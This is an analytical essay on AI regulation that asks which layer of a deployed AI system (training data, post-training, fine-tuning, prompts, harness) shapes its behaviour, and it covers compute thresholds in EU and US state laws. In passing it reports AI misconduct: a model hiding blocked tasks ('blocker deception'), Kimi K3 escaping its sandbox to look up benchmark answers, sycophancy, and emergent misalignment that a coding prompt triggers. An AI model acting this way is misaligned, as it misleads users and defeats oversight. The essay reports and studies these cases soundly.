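An agency's statute usually determines which layer it regulates. The German regulator could see that Gmail had taken over much of the work of older communications services, but it had only the EU's 2002 definition to apply. Similarly, the FCC could propose an AI label for stations but not for streaming video. *Regulation When Platforms Are Layered* (Lehr, Clark and colleagues, 2019) argues that today's internet, where companies build platforms on top of other platforms, calls for new regulatory authority. An earlier proposal by Lehr and another co-author would have given the FCC redefined powers under a new Communications Act. But new statutes are slow, and they also become outdated. The EU took sixteen years to replace its 2002 definition.

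Definitions based on a device or a type of firm are easy to apply. A customs officer can tell whether a crate contains digital tape recorders, and anyone can look up whether a company is a bank. These definitions fail when a general-purpose machine takes over the device's job, as the computer did, or when a different type of firm offers the same service, as the money-market funds did. But a wider definition can cover too much. If the 1992 act had covered any machine able to copy music, every office computer would have needed copy controls. The computer industry also consented to the act only because the definition was narrow, so the choice may have been between a narrow act and none.

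Regulation Q also shows the danger of regulating a stand-in because it is easy to measure. Lawmakers worried about reckless investment, but judging the quality of a bank's loans takes skilled examiners, while the interest rate it offers is advertised. A bank could obey the cap on rates and still lend badly. Federal Reserve History notes that historians have found other weaknesses in the banks of the period, including limits on opening branches, which left most of them poorly diversified. Because of inflation, a rate that would have looked reckless in 1936 was below the market rate in 1979, yet the cap still banned it. AI laws that use training compute as a stand-in for a model's danger face the same risk.

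### An immunity that closes off a layer

A legislature can also aim a rule at a layer that another law protects. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars US courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It overrides conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as intellectual property. Congress wanted to let services moderate what users post without becoming liable for all of it.

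California's AB 2655, a law against election deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), conflicted with this immunity. Platforms would have had to remove deepfakes of candidates close to an election when users reported them, within 72 hours according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. Elon Musk's company X and the video site Rumble were among those that sued, and Judge John Mendez ruled for them in August 2025. The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, held that the law "violates and is preempted by Section 230". Mendez declined to save any part of it, according to the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025).

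Platforms don't make these videos, but they do spread them, so Mendez was only partly right to say, "They don't have anything to do with these videos". A platform can take down a video, and it may be the only party a state can reach if the maker is anonymous or abroad. A duty to remove reported videos was therefore reasonably well placed under the definition of mismatch used for AI rules, because the platform can act and a user's report identifies the video. Section 230 blocks the duty anyway. A serious argument for blocking it is that a platform with 72 hours to judge a disputed video, and a penalty for leaving it up, has a strong incentive to delete satire along with fraud.

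California's companion law, AB 2839, targeted the deceptive content itself in the 120 days before an election. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Mendez blocked that law too in the same month, on free-speech grounds. A narrower law on deceptive content might survive, but a state that wants to hold platforms responsible for their users' videos needs Congress to amend Section 230.

The immunity covers only information that someone else provided, so a chatbot company whose own model generated the harmful text has a weaker claim to it than a platform that hosted a user's video.

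### When the rule itself drives the activity away

The Rio and Gmail fell outside existing rules because the rules did not keep up with changes in technology. Diamond did not build the Rio to escape copy controls, and nobody opened a Gmail account to avoid German registration. Savers, by contrast, left banks largely because of the cap on deposit interest. Their move is an example of displacement, in which a rule pushes an activity to a place the rule does not cover.

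A firm has a reason to move when complying costs more than switching. Written out over several years, the condition is:

**C × T > S + (L × T)**

Here C is the yearly cost of complying, S is the one-off cost of switching to a product outside the rule, L is the yearly income the firm loses by switching, and T is the number of years the firm expects the new product to stay outside the rule.

A hypothetical recorder maker sells 100,000 machines a year. Copy controls and royalties cost it $6 a machine, so C is $600,000 a year. Redesigning the machine as a computer accessory would cost $1 million, plus $100,000 a year in lost sales.

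| Situation | Cost of complying | Cost of switching | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap stays open for three years | $1.8 million | $1.3 million | The firm switches |
| The gap stays open for one year | $0.6 million | $1.1 million | The firm stays |
| Three years, but complying costs only $4 a machine | $1.2 million | $1.3 million | The firm stays |

At $6 a machine, the firm breaks even after two years. If a legislature could close the gap within that time, it would keep the firm under the rule without reducing the duty. Raising the cost of the duty while leaving the gap open would give the firm more reason to use the gap.

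The same reasoning explains the pattern in the money-market figures. Suppose a saver has $2,000 in a bank that can legally pay at most 5 per cent, and would want at least $50 more a year to make up for the trouble of moving and the loss of insurance. The saver stays if a fund pays 6 per cent, a gain of $20, but leaves if it pays 12 per cent, a gain of $140. Someone with $20,000 would have left at 6 per cent, for a gain of $200. Without any change to the rule, a cap can therefore do no harm for decades and then lead savers to empty their accounts within a few years once market rates rise.

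Numerical thresholds are especially easy to avoid for anyone just above them. The failed California bill set a $10 million threshold for fine-tuning, so a firm planning to spend $10.2 million could have avoided the bill's duties by cutting its budget by 2 per cent.

The inequality leaves out some things that matter. A firm may stay under a rule because its customers value the protection, as depositors value insurance. Moving out of a rule's reach does harm only if the risk moves too. If the invented recorder maker switched to an accessory that, like the Rio, could not pass music on, the record companies would have little to complain about.

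### A 1991 phrase that covered AI voices

In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them to skip the state's primary. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already prohibited calls to homes and mobile phones that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" unless the person called had agreed beforehand, with exceptions such as emergencies.

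Within three weeks the FCC, which had begun looking into the question the previous November, ruled that the phrase covers AI-generated voices. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) explains that such a voice is artificial because no person is speaking the message. No commenter disagreed. The law firm Cooley notes in *FCC* (2024) that the ruling could take effect immediately because the agency presented it as a clarification of existing rules.

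The wording still applies because "artificial" describes what the listener hears, not the equipment that produces it. Congress did not define the word, so it is not limited to the machines of 1991 and covers a neural network as well as an early speech synthesiser. The duty also falls on a suitable party, the caller, who decides whether to use an artificial voice and can ask for consent. An investigator does not need to know whose model made the voice.

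Another part of the same act restricts calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", which Congress defined by its mechanism, as equipment that can store or produce numbers using a random or sequential number generator. Companies later switched to software that dials from lists of customers. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held unanimously that equipment must use such a generator to qualify, which excluded most of the newer systems. Congress wrote both phrases in the same year to address the same nuisance, but the one that described a mechanism has applied much less well to newer technology.

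Broad wording also covers calls that people may not mind. The FCC accepted that not every AI call is deceptive or annoying, but it refused to exempt technology said to be as good as a live agent. One unclear case is software that changes a call-centre worker's accent as they talk. The sound is partly synthetic, but a person is still speaking, so the FCC's reason does not quite fit. Courts may also disagree with the FCC, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that federal trial judges need not follow the agency's readings of the act.

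The act still covers only one channel. It would not have applied if the person who cloned Biden's voice had put the same message in an online video.

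## Which layer determines how a deployed AI system behaves?

A layer determines a behaviour to the extent that changing only that layer changes the behaviour. Outsiders can seldom run this test, as in the homework example. Researchers have approximated it in experiments, and AI companies have sometimes run it accidentally on their customers. The results depend heavily on which behaviour is tested.

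### Training data

The cleanest experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), varied the text that models learn from. The researchers trained a set of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed documents on the kinds of biology that could help someone make a weapon.

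Their filter had two stages. Software searched every document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and passed the roughly 92 per cent that contained few or none of them. A small classifier then checked whether each remaining document dealt with dangerous biology. Running it took 0.83 per cent as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged.

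Measuring what a model doesn't know is difficult. The standard benchmark offers four answers per question, and a program that always picks the longest one scores 46 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options together. On that version the filtered models did about as well as chance, while their scores in unrelated subjects held up.

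The filtered models also resisted relearning what they lacked during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of material. Safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much, and even harmless further training weakened some of them.

The filter adds little computation if the developer applies it before training, but applying it to a finished model means training the model again. Outsiders also have little way of knowing whether a developer has used one. O'Brien and colleagues found several leading developers that mentioned filtering their data, but none that gave precise details of what they had removed. The experiment's evidence is also limited, because its models were far smaller than commercial ones and a test of biology facts does not measure whether a person could do the laboratory work.

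A commercial case from October 2026 produced a much smaller effect. While preparing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI found that the model's ability to break into software rose steadily during training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the rise to security material scattered through the general data used midway through training, and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

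Moonshot then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
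| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security data left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The score rose by 57.2 points between K3 and the unfiltered K3.1 Pro. Removing the data lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The share of tasks on which attacks failed doubled from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which is some protection, but anyone who wanted a stronger free model for hacking could use DeepSeek's. Moonshot's defence is that it does not want open models to extend what attackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

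Two differences probably explain why filtering had a much larger effect in the laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues removed the material before any training began, whereas K3.1 Pro is "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and the filtering did not cover K3's original training data. The subject matter also differs. A model can't reproduce an obscure fact about a virus if that fact was missing from its training data, but it can work out much of an attack on software from general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

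Only Moonshot could make the comparison, because no one else has the version with the security data left in. People who download the released model can measure how well it hacks, but not how much removing the data changed that. Maier suggests asking other developers to publish the same before-and-after figures.

### A post-training update

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. One signal might reflect whether an answer is correct, another whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes the assistant's character.

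On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses that term for a model that single-mindedly pursues human approval. ChatGPT began to flatter people, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes together had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tried it separately.

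OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly" off, but no test measured sycophancy, and the company launched the update.

OpenAI repaired ChatGPT at two layers. Late on Sunday 27 April, it edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI controlled both layers, so it could use the partial fix while it prepared the complete one. A company that rents its model from someone else could have made only the system prompt change itself.

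The episode is persuasive but rough evidence about which layer determines behavior. OpenAI gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became. The update also combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, so OpenAI can attribute the sycophancy to the whole update more confidently than to any one change. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations, is closer to a product feature than to training. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

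Users could see that the answers had changed, but not why. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that it had explained too little in its release notes.

### Narrow fine-tuning

A downstream modifier usually trains a model for one job, but the training can also change how the model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the resulting model, when asked about subjects other than code, praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley's team found that it gave such answers about a fifth of the time on eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Researchers call this effect emergent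 misalignment.

Later work found the same effect well beyond code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any field made the model broadly malicious, while correct answers did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, the copy trained on bad car advice gave robbing a bank as its first suggestion. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and a firm checking its own training data is more likely to miss them.

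*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the code experiment on four models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family. For comparison, the researchers gave a second copy of each model the same training with secure code. Training on insecure code lowered the alignment score of all four models.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found a pattern, which they named a "toxic persona", that grew stronger in every misaligned copy they examined. Strengthening the pattern artificially made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. One interpretation is that the base model had already learned to imitate villains from its training text, and that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers made it do so more often. If so, the firm that fine-tunes the model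 triggers behavior that originated in the layer below.

Two other findings fit this reading. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary human-written data instead of synthetic bad advice, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. A tutoring specialist with ordinary, somewhat messy lessons therefore runs a smaller risk than the headline experiments imply.

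Findings differ on how easily a firm can repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 harmless examples and found that the models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a question contained a reminder of the training that had misaligned them.

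In their clearest demonstration, they fine-tuned a model in a single round on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked it the eight standard questions with no system prompt, and again with a harmless one that told it to format its answer as code.

| Model | Share of insecure code in the mix | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding system prompt |
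|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Someone who tested the fine-tuned GPT-4o without a system prompt would have found almost nothing wrong with it, and the app company that later wrote the prompt would have done nothing wrong by any ordinary standard. The researchers say their experiments are small and artificial, but real training sets do mix a little bad material with a lot of good.

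Fine-tuning is also hard to inspect. The firm that fine-tunes a model holds the data, and so does the original developer if the fine-tuning runs on the developer's own service, as it did for the GPT models. If the firm downloads open weights instead, the original developer sees nothing. The app company usually sees only a model that has passed its tests, regardless of any legal duties on the firm that tuned it.

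### System prompts and product instructions

A system prompt can change an assistant's behavior within minutes, without any training. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who mention it in posts on X. For several hours on 14 May 2025, it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

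xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that whoever did it had got round its review process for prompt changes. xAI reversed the edit and promised further checks. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) notes.

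In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI again said that the underlying model was not the cause. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, to the code that feeds the bot its instructions. The update had brought back old lines telling Grok to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering, some of which were extremist. (The later scandal over Grok's images is a separate matter.)

One person with access can make such a change with a few lines of text. xAI did not say how many replies were affected in May, but the strange answers began and ended with the edit, which is good evidence that it caused them. That evidence still comes from a company that would rather blame a stray edit than its model. The Decoder reported that Grok had also cast doubt on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not said whether the May edit was responsible. Outsiders had no way to check. After the May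 incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts, so anyone can now read the ones it posts.

OpenAI has used the same layer to improve behaviour. In November 2026 it released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than their predecessor did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". A user might believe the model had finished a job it had been unable to do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that instructions added in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

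The tendency comes from training, and the instructions suppress it without removing it. Because those instructions belong to Codex, another company that rents the same model for its own coding tool gets the tendency without them, unless it writes similar ones. Two products with identical weights could therefore differ in how honestly they report a failed task, and testing the model alone would not show which product a customer should trust.

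Models follow instructions only because post-training has taught them to. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt in April 2025, the edit reduced the model's sycophancy but did not eliminate it, and the company still had to replace the model.

### Tools, permissions and computing time

The harness determines what a model can access and how long it can work. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models, which lacked the knowledge, did well when given the abstract. A search tool could supply the same kind of text, so a company that adds one can restore some of what the developer removed. The researchers point out that such a model gives an attacker limited help, since the attacker could run the search without it.

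Effects on coding ability are smaller but easier to measure. The coding company Cursor makes both a harness and a model, Composer 2.5, which it built by further training Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* compares Composer 2.5 with two stronger general models on an index of coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Anthropic's harness and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65 in OpenAI's, both at top settings. Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's harness, where the other two models both scored lower than it did. Whether these two models ranked above or below Composer therefore depended partly on the harness, though the settings for how long each model reasons may account for some of the difference.

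Cursor's own benchmark shows the effect of reasoning time more clearly. Raising the reasoning setting from the default to the highest increased Opus 4.7's score from 61.6 to 64.8 per cent and GPT-5.5's from 59.2 to 64.3 per cent. Higher settings also take longer and cost more. A later model, Opus 4.8, took 8.8 minutes per task at a medium setting and 17.7 minutes at the maximum.

Developers treat the choice of tools and harness as part of any score. Moonshot AI's data sheet *Kimi K3* lists results for several tests both with and without tools, and names the harness used for its coding results. Without this information, readers can't tell what setup produced a score.

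The US standards agency NIST tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps to complete. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026, averaged 11 steps, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. For this dangerous capability, the choice of model made a large difference on the same task.

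But the result also depended on conditions that a model developer may not control. Someone had to give the model access to the network and pay for its computing time, and nobody was defending the network. NIST's figures don't separate the effects of these conditions, so we can't tell from them how far K3 would have got with half the budget.

More basically, permissions determine what a model can do, as long as they hold. If the homework company disconnects its app from email, the same model can still write a bad message to a parent but cannot send it. No experiment is needed to establish that. But such limits sometimes fail. Constantin notes that in August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped the sandbox, or sealed test environment, in which it was running and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

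### Does one layer dominate?

Base training is the best candidate for a dominant layer. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 statement by other researchers that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities" and mostly adds a thin covering that further training can remove. Their own results fit this view, since removing knowledge at the start worked far better than suppressing it later.

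Kimi K3.1 Pro does not fit the 2023 statement. It shares its base with K3, yet its score on Moonshot's hacking test more than doubled after Moonshot put much more computing into the later stages of training. The statement dates from before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning, and it no longer holds as a general rule. A developer's training as a whole still seems the most likely layer to determine capability, but the first round alone does not determine it.

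Other behaviour can depend more on another layer than on all of the developer's training. According to xAI, in May 2025 the same model answered baseball questions normally one day and lectured people about South Africa the next.

How much a layer seems to matter also depends on what varies in the comparison. Suppose ten companies build homework apps on one model. Every difference in how the apps treat children must come from the prompts, the harnesses and the apps themselves, so an observer might conclude that the model hardly matters. If one company instead tries ten models in the same app, every difference comes from the models, and a second observer would conclude the opposite. Both observers would have measured correctly, but neither result would apply to AI systems in general.

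Ranking the layers is even harder when their effects combine. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time with the coding prompt and under 0.4 per cent of the time without it, so the prompt accounts for nearly all of the misbehaviour. But if the original GPT-4o gives almost no such answers with the same prompt, then by the same reasoning the fine-tuning also accounts for nearly all of it. The two shares would add up to almost 200 per cent because the misbehaviour required both layers. A court could still divide the blame, but it would have to base the division on who ought to have taken care rather than on these measurements.

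Companies are also beginning to build layers together. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 inside a simulated copy of its own harness, so the model learned to use that harness's tools. It makes little sense to divide Composer's skill in that harness between the weights and the software, because each was built partly to suit the other.

No single layer dominates behaviour in general. The claim that one layer dominates is easier to defend for a particular type of behaviour, although each type has exceptions.

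| Type of behaviour | Layers with the most influence | How another layer can change it | Who can see the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability, such as writing attacks on software | The developer's training data and later training | A search tool can supply missing facts, and more computing time can raise performance | The developer; outsiders can test the model but not inspect the data |
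| General disposition, such as flattery or malice on many subjects | Post-training and fine-tuning | A system prompt can soften a tendency or bring out a hidden one | Whoever trained the model last, if they test for it |
| Conduct in a particular product, such as hiding a failed task or raising politics unasked | System prompt and product instructions | Training affects which bad habits the instructions have to correct | The product company, unless it publishes its instructions |
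| Power to act in the world, such as sending email or entering a network | Tools, permissions and computing budget | A capable model may find a way round its limits | The company that runs the harness |

The evidence for the second row is the least settled. Sycophancy in ChatGPT came from post-training, and emergent misalignment comes from fine-tuning, but Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the model a firm starts from also matters. The evidence for the third row comes mostly from companies' accounts of their own products.

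The dangerous meal plan from the homework app could belong to either of those rows. If the tutoring specialist's fine-tuning rewarded full and obliging answers, the model would be too obliging in every app that used it, and correcting one app's prompt would protect only that app's pupils. If the homework company's prompt forbade the model to turn down a homework question, the same model might be cautious in other apps, and changing that one sentence of the prompt would be faster and cheaper than retraining the model.

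## Should the law target the model, its use or the company behind it?

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about how AI is used. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put most of its duties on systems meant for sensitive purposes such as hiring or marking exams. A language model that can write poems, computer code and rejection letters has no single purpose, so the proposal placed few duties on the company that trained it. A small firm that turned the same model into an exam marker would have had to meet all the high-risk duties, including those about training data it had never seen.

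ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the member states were still working on the AI Act. The version they adopted in 2024 kept the rules on uses and added a chapter on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that model developers have a particular responsibility because companies that build on a model need to understand what it can do.

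Three US states have since passed laws that also start from the model. Critics would rather regulate how people use AI, or the large companies that develop it. Regulating use would change the law's target, but a law that starts from the company binds many of the same developers as one that starts from the model. Supporters of those last two approaches therefore disagree mostly about what should trigger the law and how much of a company's conduct it should cover.

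### Estimating training compute

A law about models needs a test for which models it covers, and legislators have settled on the amount of computation used in training. For many language models, a developer can estimate it with a short formula:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, or weights, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. To process one token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result, which takes about two operations per weight. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more per weight, for a total of about six.

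The guidelines apply the formula to an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. They also list a model with only 600 million parameters that took more compute, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By the formula, its developer must have used about 36 trillion tokens.

Of those two models, only the smaller exceeds the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more compute than that and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only an indication, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, and a model below the threshold can exceptionally qualify if it is versatile enough. The Commission first suggested 10^22, according to Slaughter and May's *Long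 awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. It raised the figure after deciding that several of the models on which it had based the lower one were academic or non-profit research projects. The Stack reported in July 2025 that the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10^23, and another 126 that might be.

The Act presumes that a model above the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

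These numbers are easier to grasp as computing time. Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice. A thousand such chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about three days. Ten thousand would need about four weeks to reach 10^25, and a hundred thousand would need the same time to reach 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws.

### Who is covered in California, New York and Illinois

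The three state laws share most of their definitions, word for word in places. All three define a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts operations from the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer toward this threshold. A company that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for base training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model, although neither stage would qualify alone. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) have the same rule. The EU reaches a similar result by treating a provider's own later training as part of the same model,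 as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Compute test | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developer's own later training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
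| Test for a "large" developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Distinctive feature | Yearly review of the definitions | Covers only models developed, deployed or operating in the state; exempts academic research at its universities | Yearly independent audits of large developers |

The New York dates come from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Illinois signing and effective dates come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

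Every frontier developer must publish basic information about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only developers that count as large under the revenue test must also publish and follow a safety framework. A start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had no revenue yet would not count as large, whatever models it had trained.

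The tutoring specialist behind the homework app would not be a frontier developer in California or New York, even if the model it started from had passed 10^26 operations, because both statutes require the developer itself to have used, or intend to use, that much computation. The Illinois definition is less explicit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, included two sentences on who counts as the developer when an unaffiliated party modifies a model, but the enacted law leaves them out. The EU has a separate test for those who modify a model, based on a third of the original model's compute.

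Bargaining as well as technical judgement shaped these tests. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers raised SB 53's revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million, dropped coverage of models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. New York's bill originally required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, but lawmakers replaced that with California's test, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

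### When compute is a poor guide to capability

The case for a compute threshold depends on a link between how much computation goes into a model and how dangerous it can be. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. Four developments have made the proxy less reliable.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens of text, and the developer trains a 10-billion-parameter model on them. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Generating the text takes about two operations per weight per token, or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate the text, including any text it threw away, toward the 10^25 FLOP threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, unless the text is public. It need not count the compute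 used to train the larger model. The total is about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the threshold. Only the smaller model's own training counts toward the separate 10^23 threshold, so the model would fall below that too.

The Commission had reason to leave out the larger model's training, because otherwise a tiny model that had learned only to summarise emails in a larger one's style would be assigned the larger one's whole total. But the exclusion means that a developer can transfer some of the ability of a model with a high total to one with a low total. The state laws do not mention generated training data, so it is unclear whether generating it counts towards a model's total under them.

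The growth of post-training creates a different problem. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, developers spent roughly 99 per cent of their training compute on pre-training. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cites industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 per cent by mid-2025. The laws count this compute but treat every operation as equal, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning may improve a particular skill much more than one spent on pre-training. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has the same base as K3 but is much better at hacking. A compute test would treat the two models alike unless the extra training pushed K3.1 Pro over a threshold.

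A model can also improve after training if it has more time to work on each answer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it replies, and a smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. A paper from Microsoft put o1-mini's size at about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the figure may be wrong. If it is right, OpenAI would have needed about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP by the formula, more than four times as many as the 600-million-parameter model in the Commission's list. So o1-mini was almost certainly below the threshold. The reasoning settings that raised scores on Cursor's benchmark work the same way, and training compute does not change when a customer chooses a higher one.

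The fourth development is progress in algorithms, which lets developers get the same ability from less computation. If training became twice as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a little over three years, and no state law would cover a model that had it. Meanwhile, falling computing costs bring a growing number of ordinary models above the thresholds. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold, which dates from 2023, in the coming months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and miss dangerous ones in the same year. Covering too many is also a problem because few officials have the expertise to review them.

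Developers can also influence the count. If a training run fails halfway and restarts from a saved copy, someone has to decide whether the repeated work counts. The Commission has answered several such questions, but the state laws leave most of them open, so the same model could be covered in one state and not in another. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer that honestly reports 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

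### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of the threshold reply that it only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. It suits that purpose because a developer can calculate its compute budget before training starts, whereas tests of dangerous abilities can't be run until the model exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, which can be before the model exists.

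Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose compute triggers, but they concede that the law uses proxies all the time and that nobody has found a better trigger based on a model's properties. They also give a good reason not to use dangerous abilities as the trigger. If a law applied only to models with a known dangerous ability, developers would have an incentive not to look for one.

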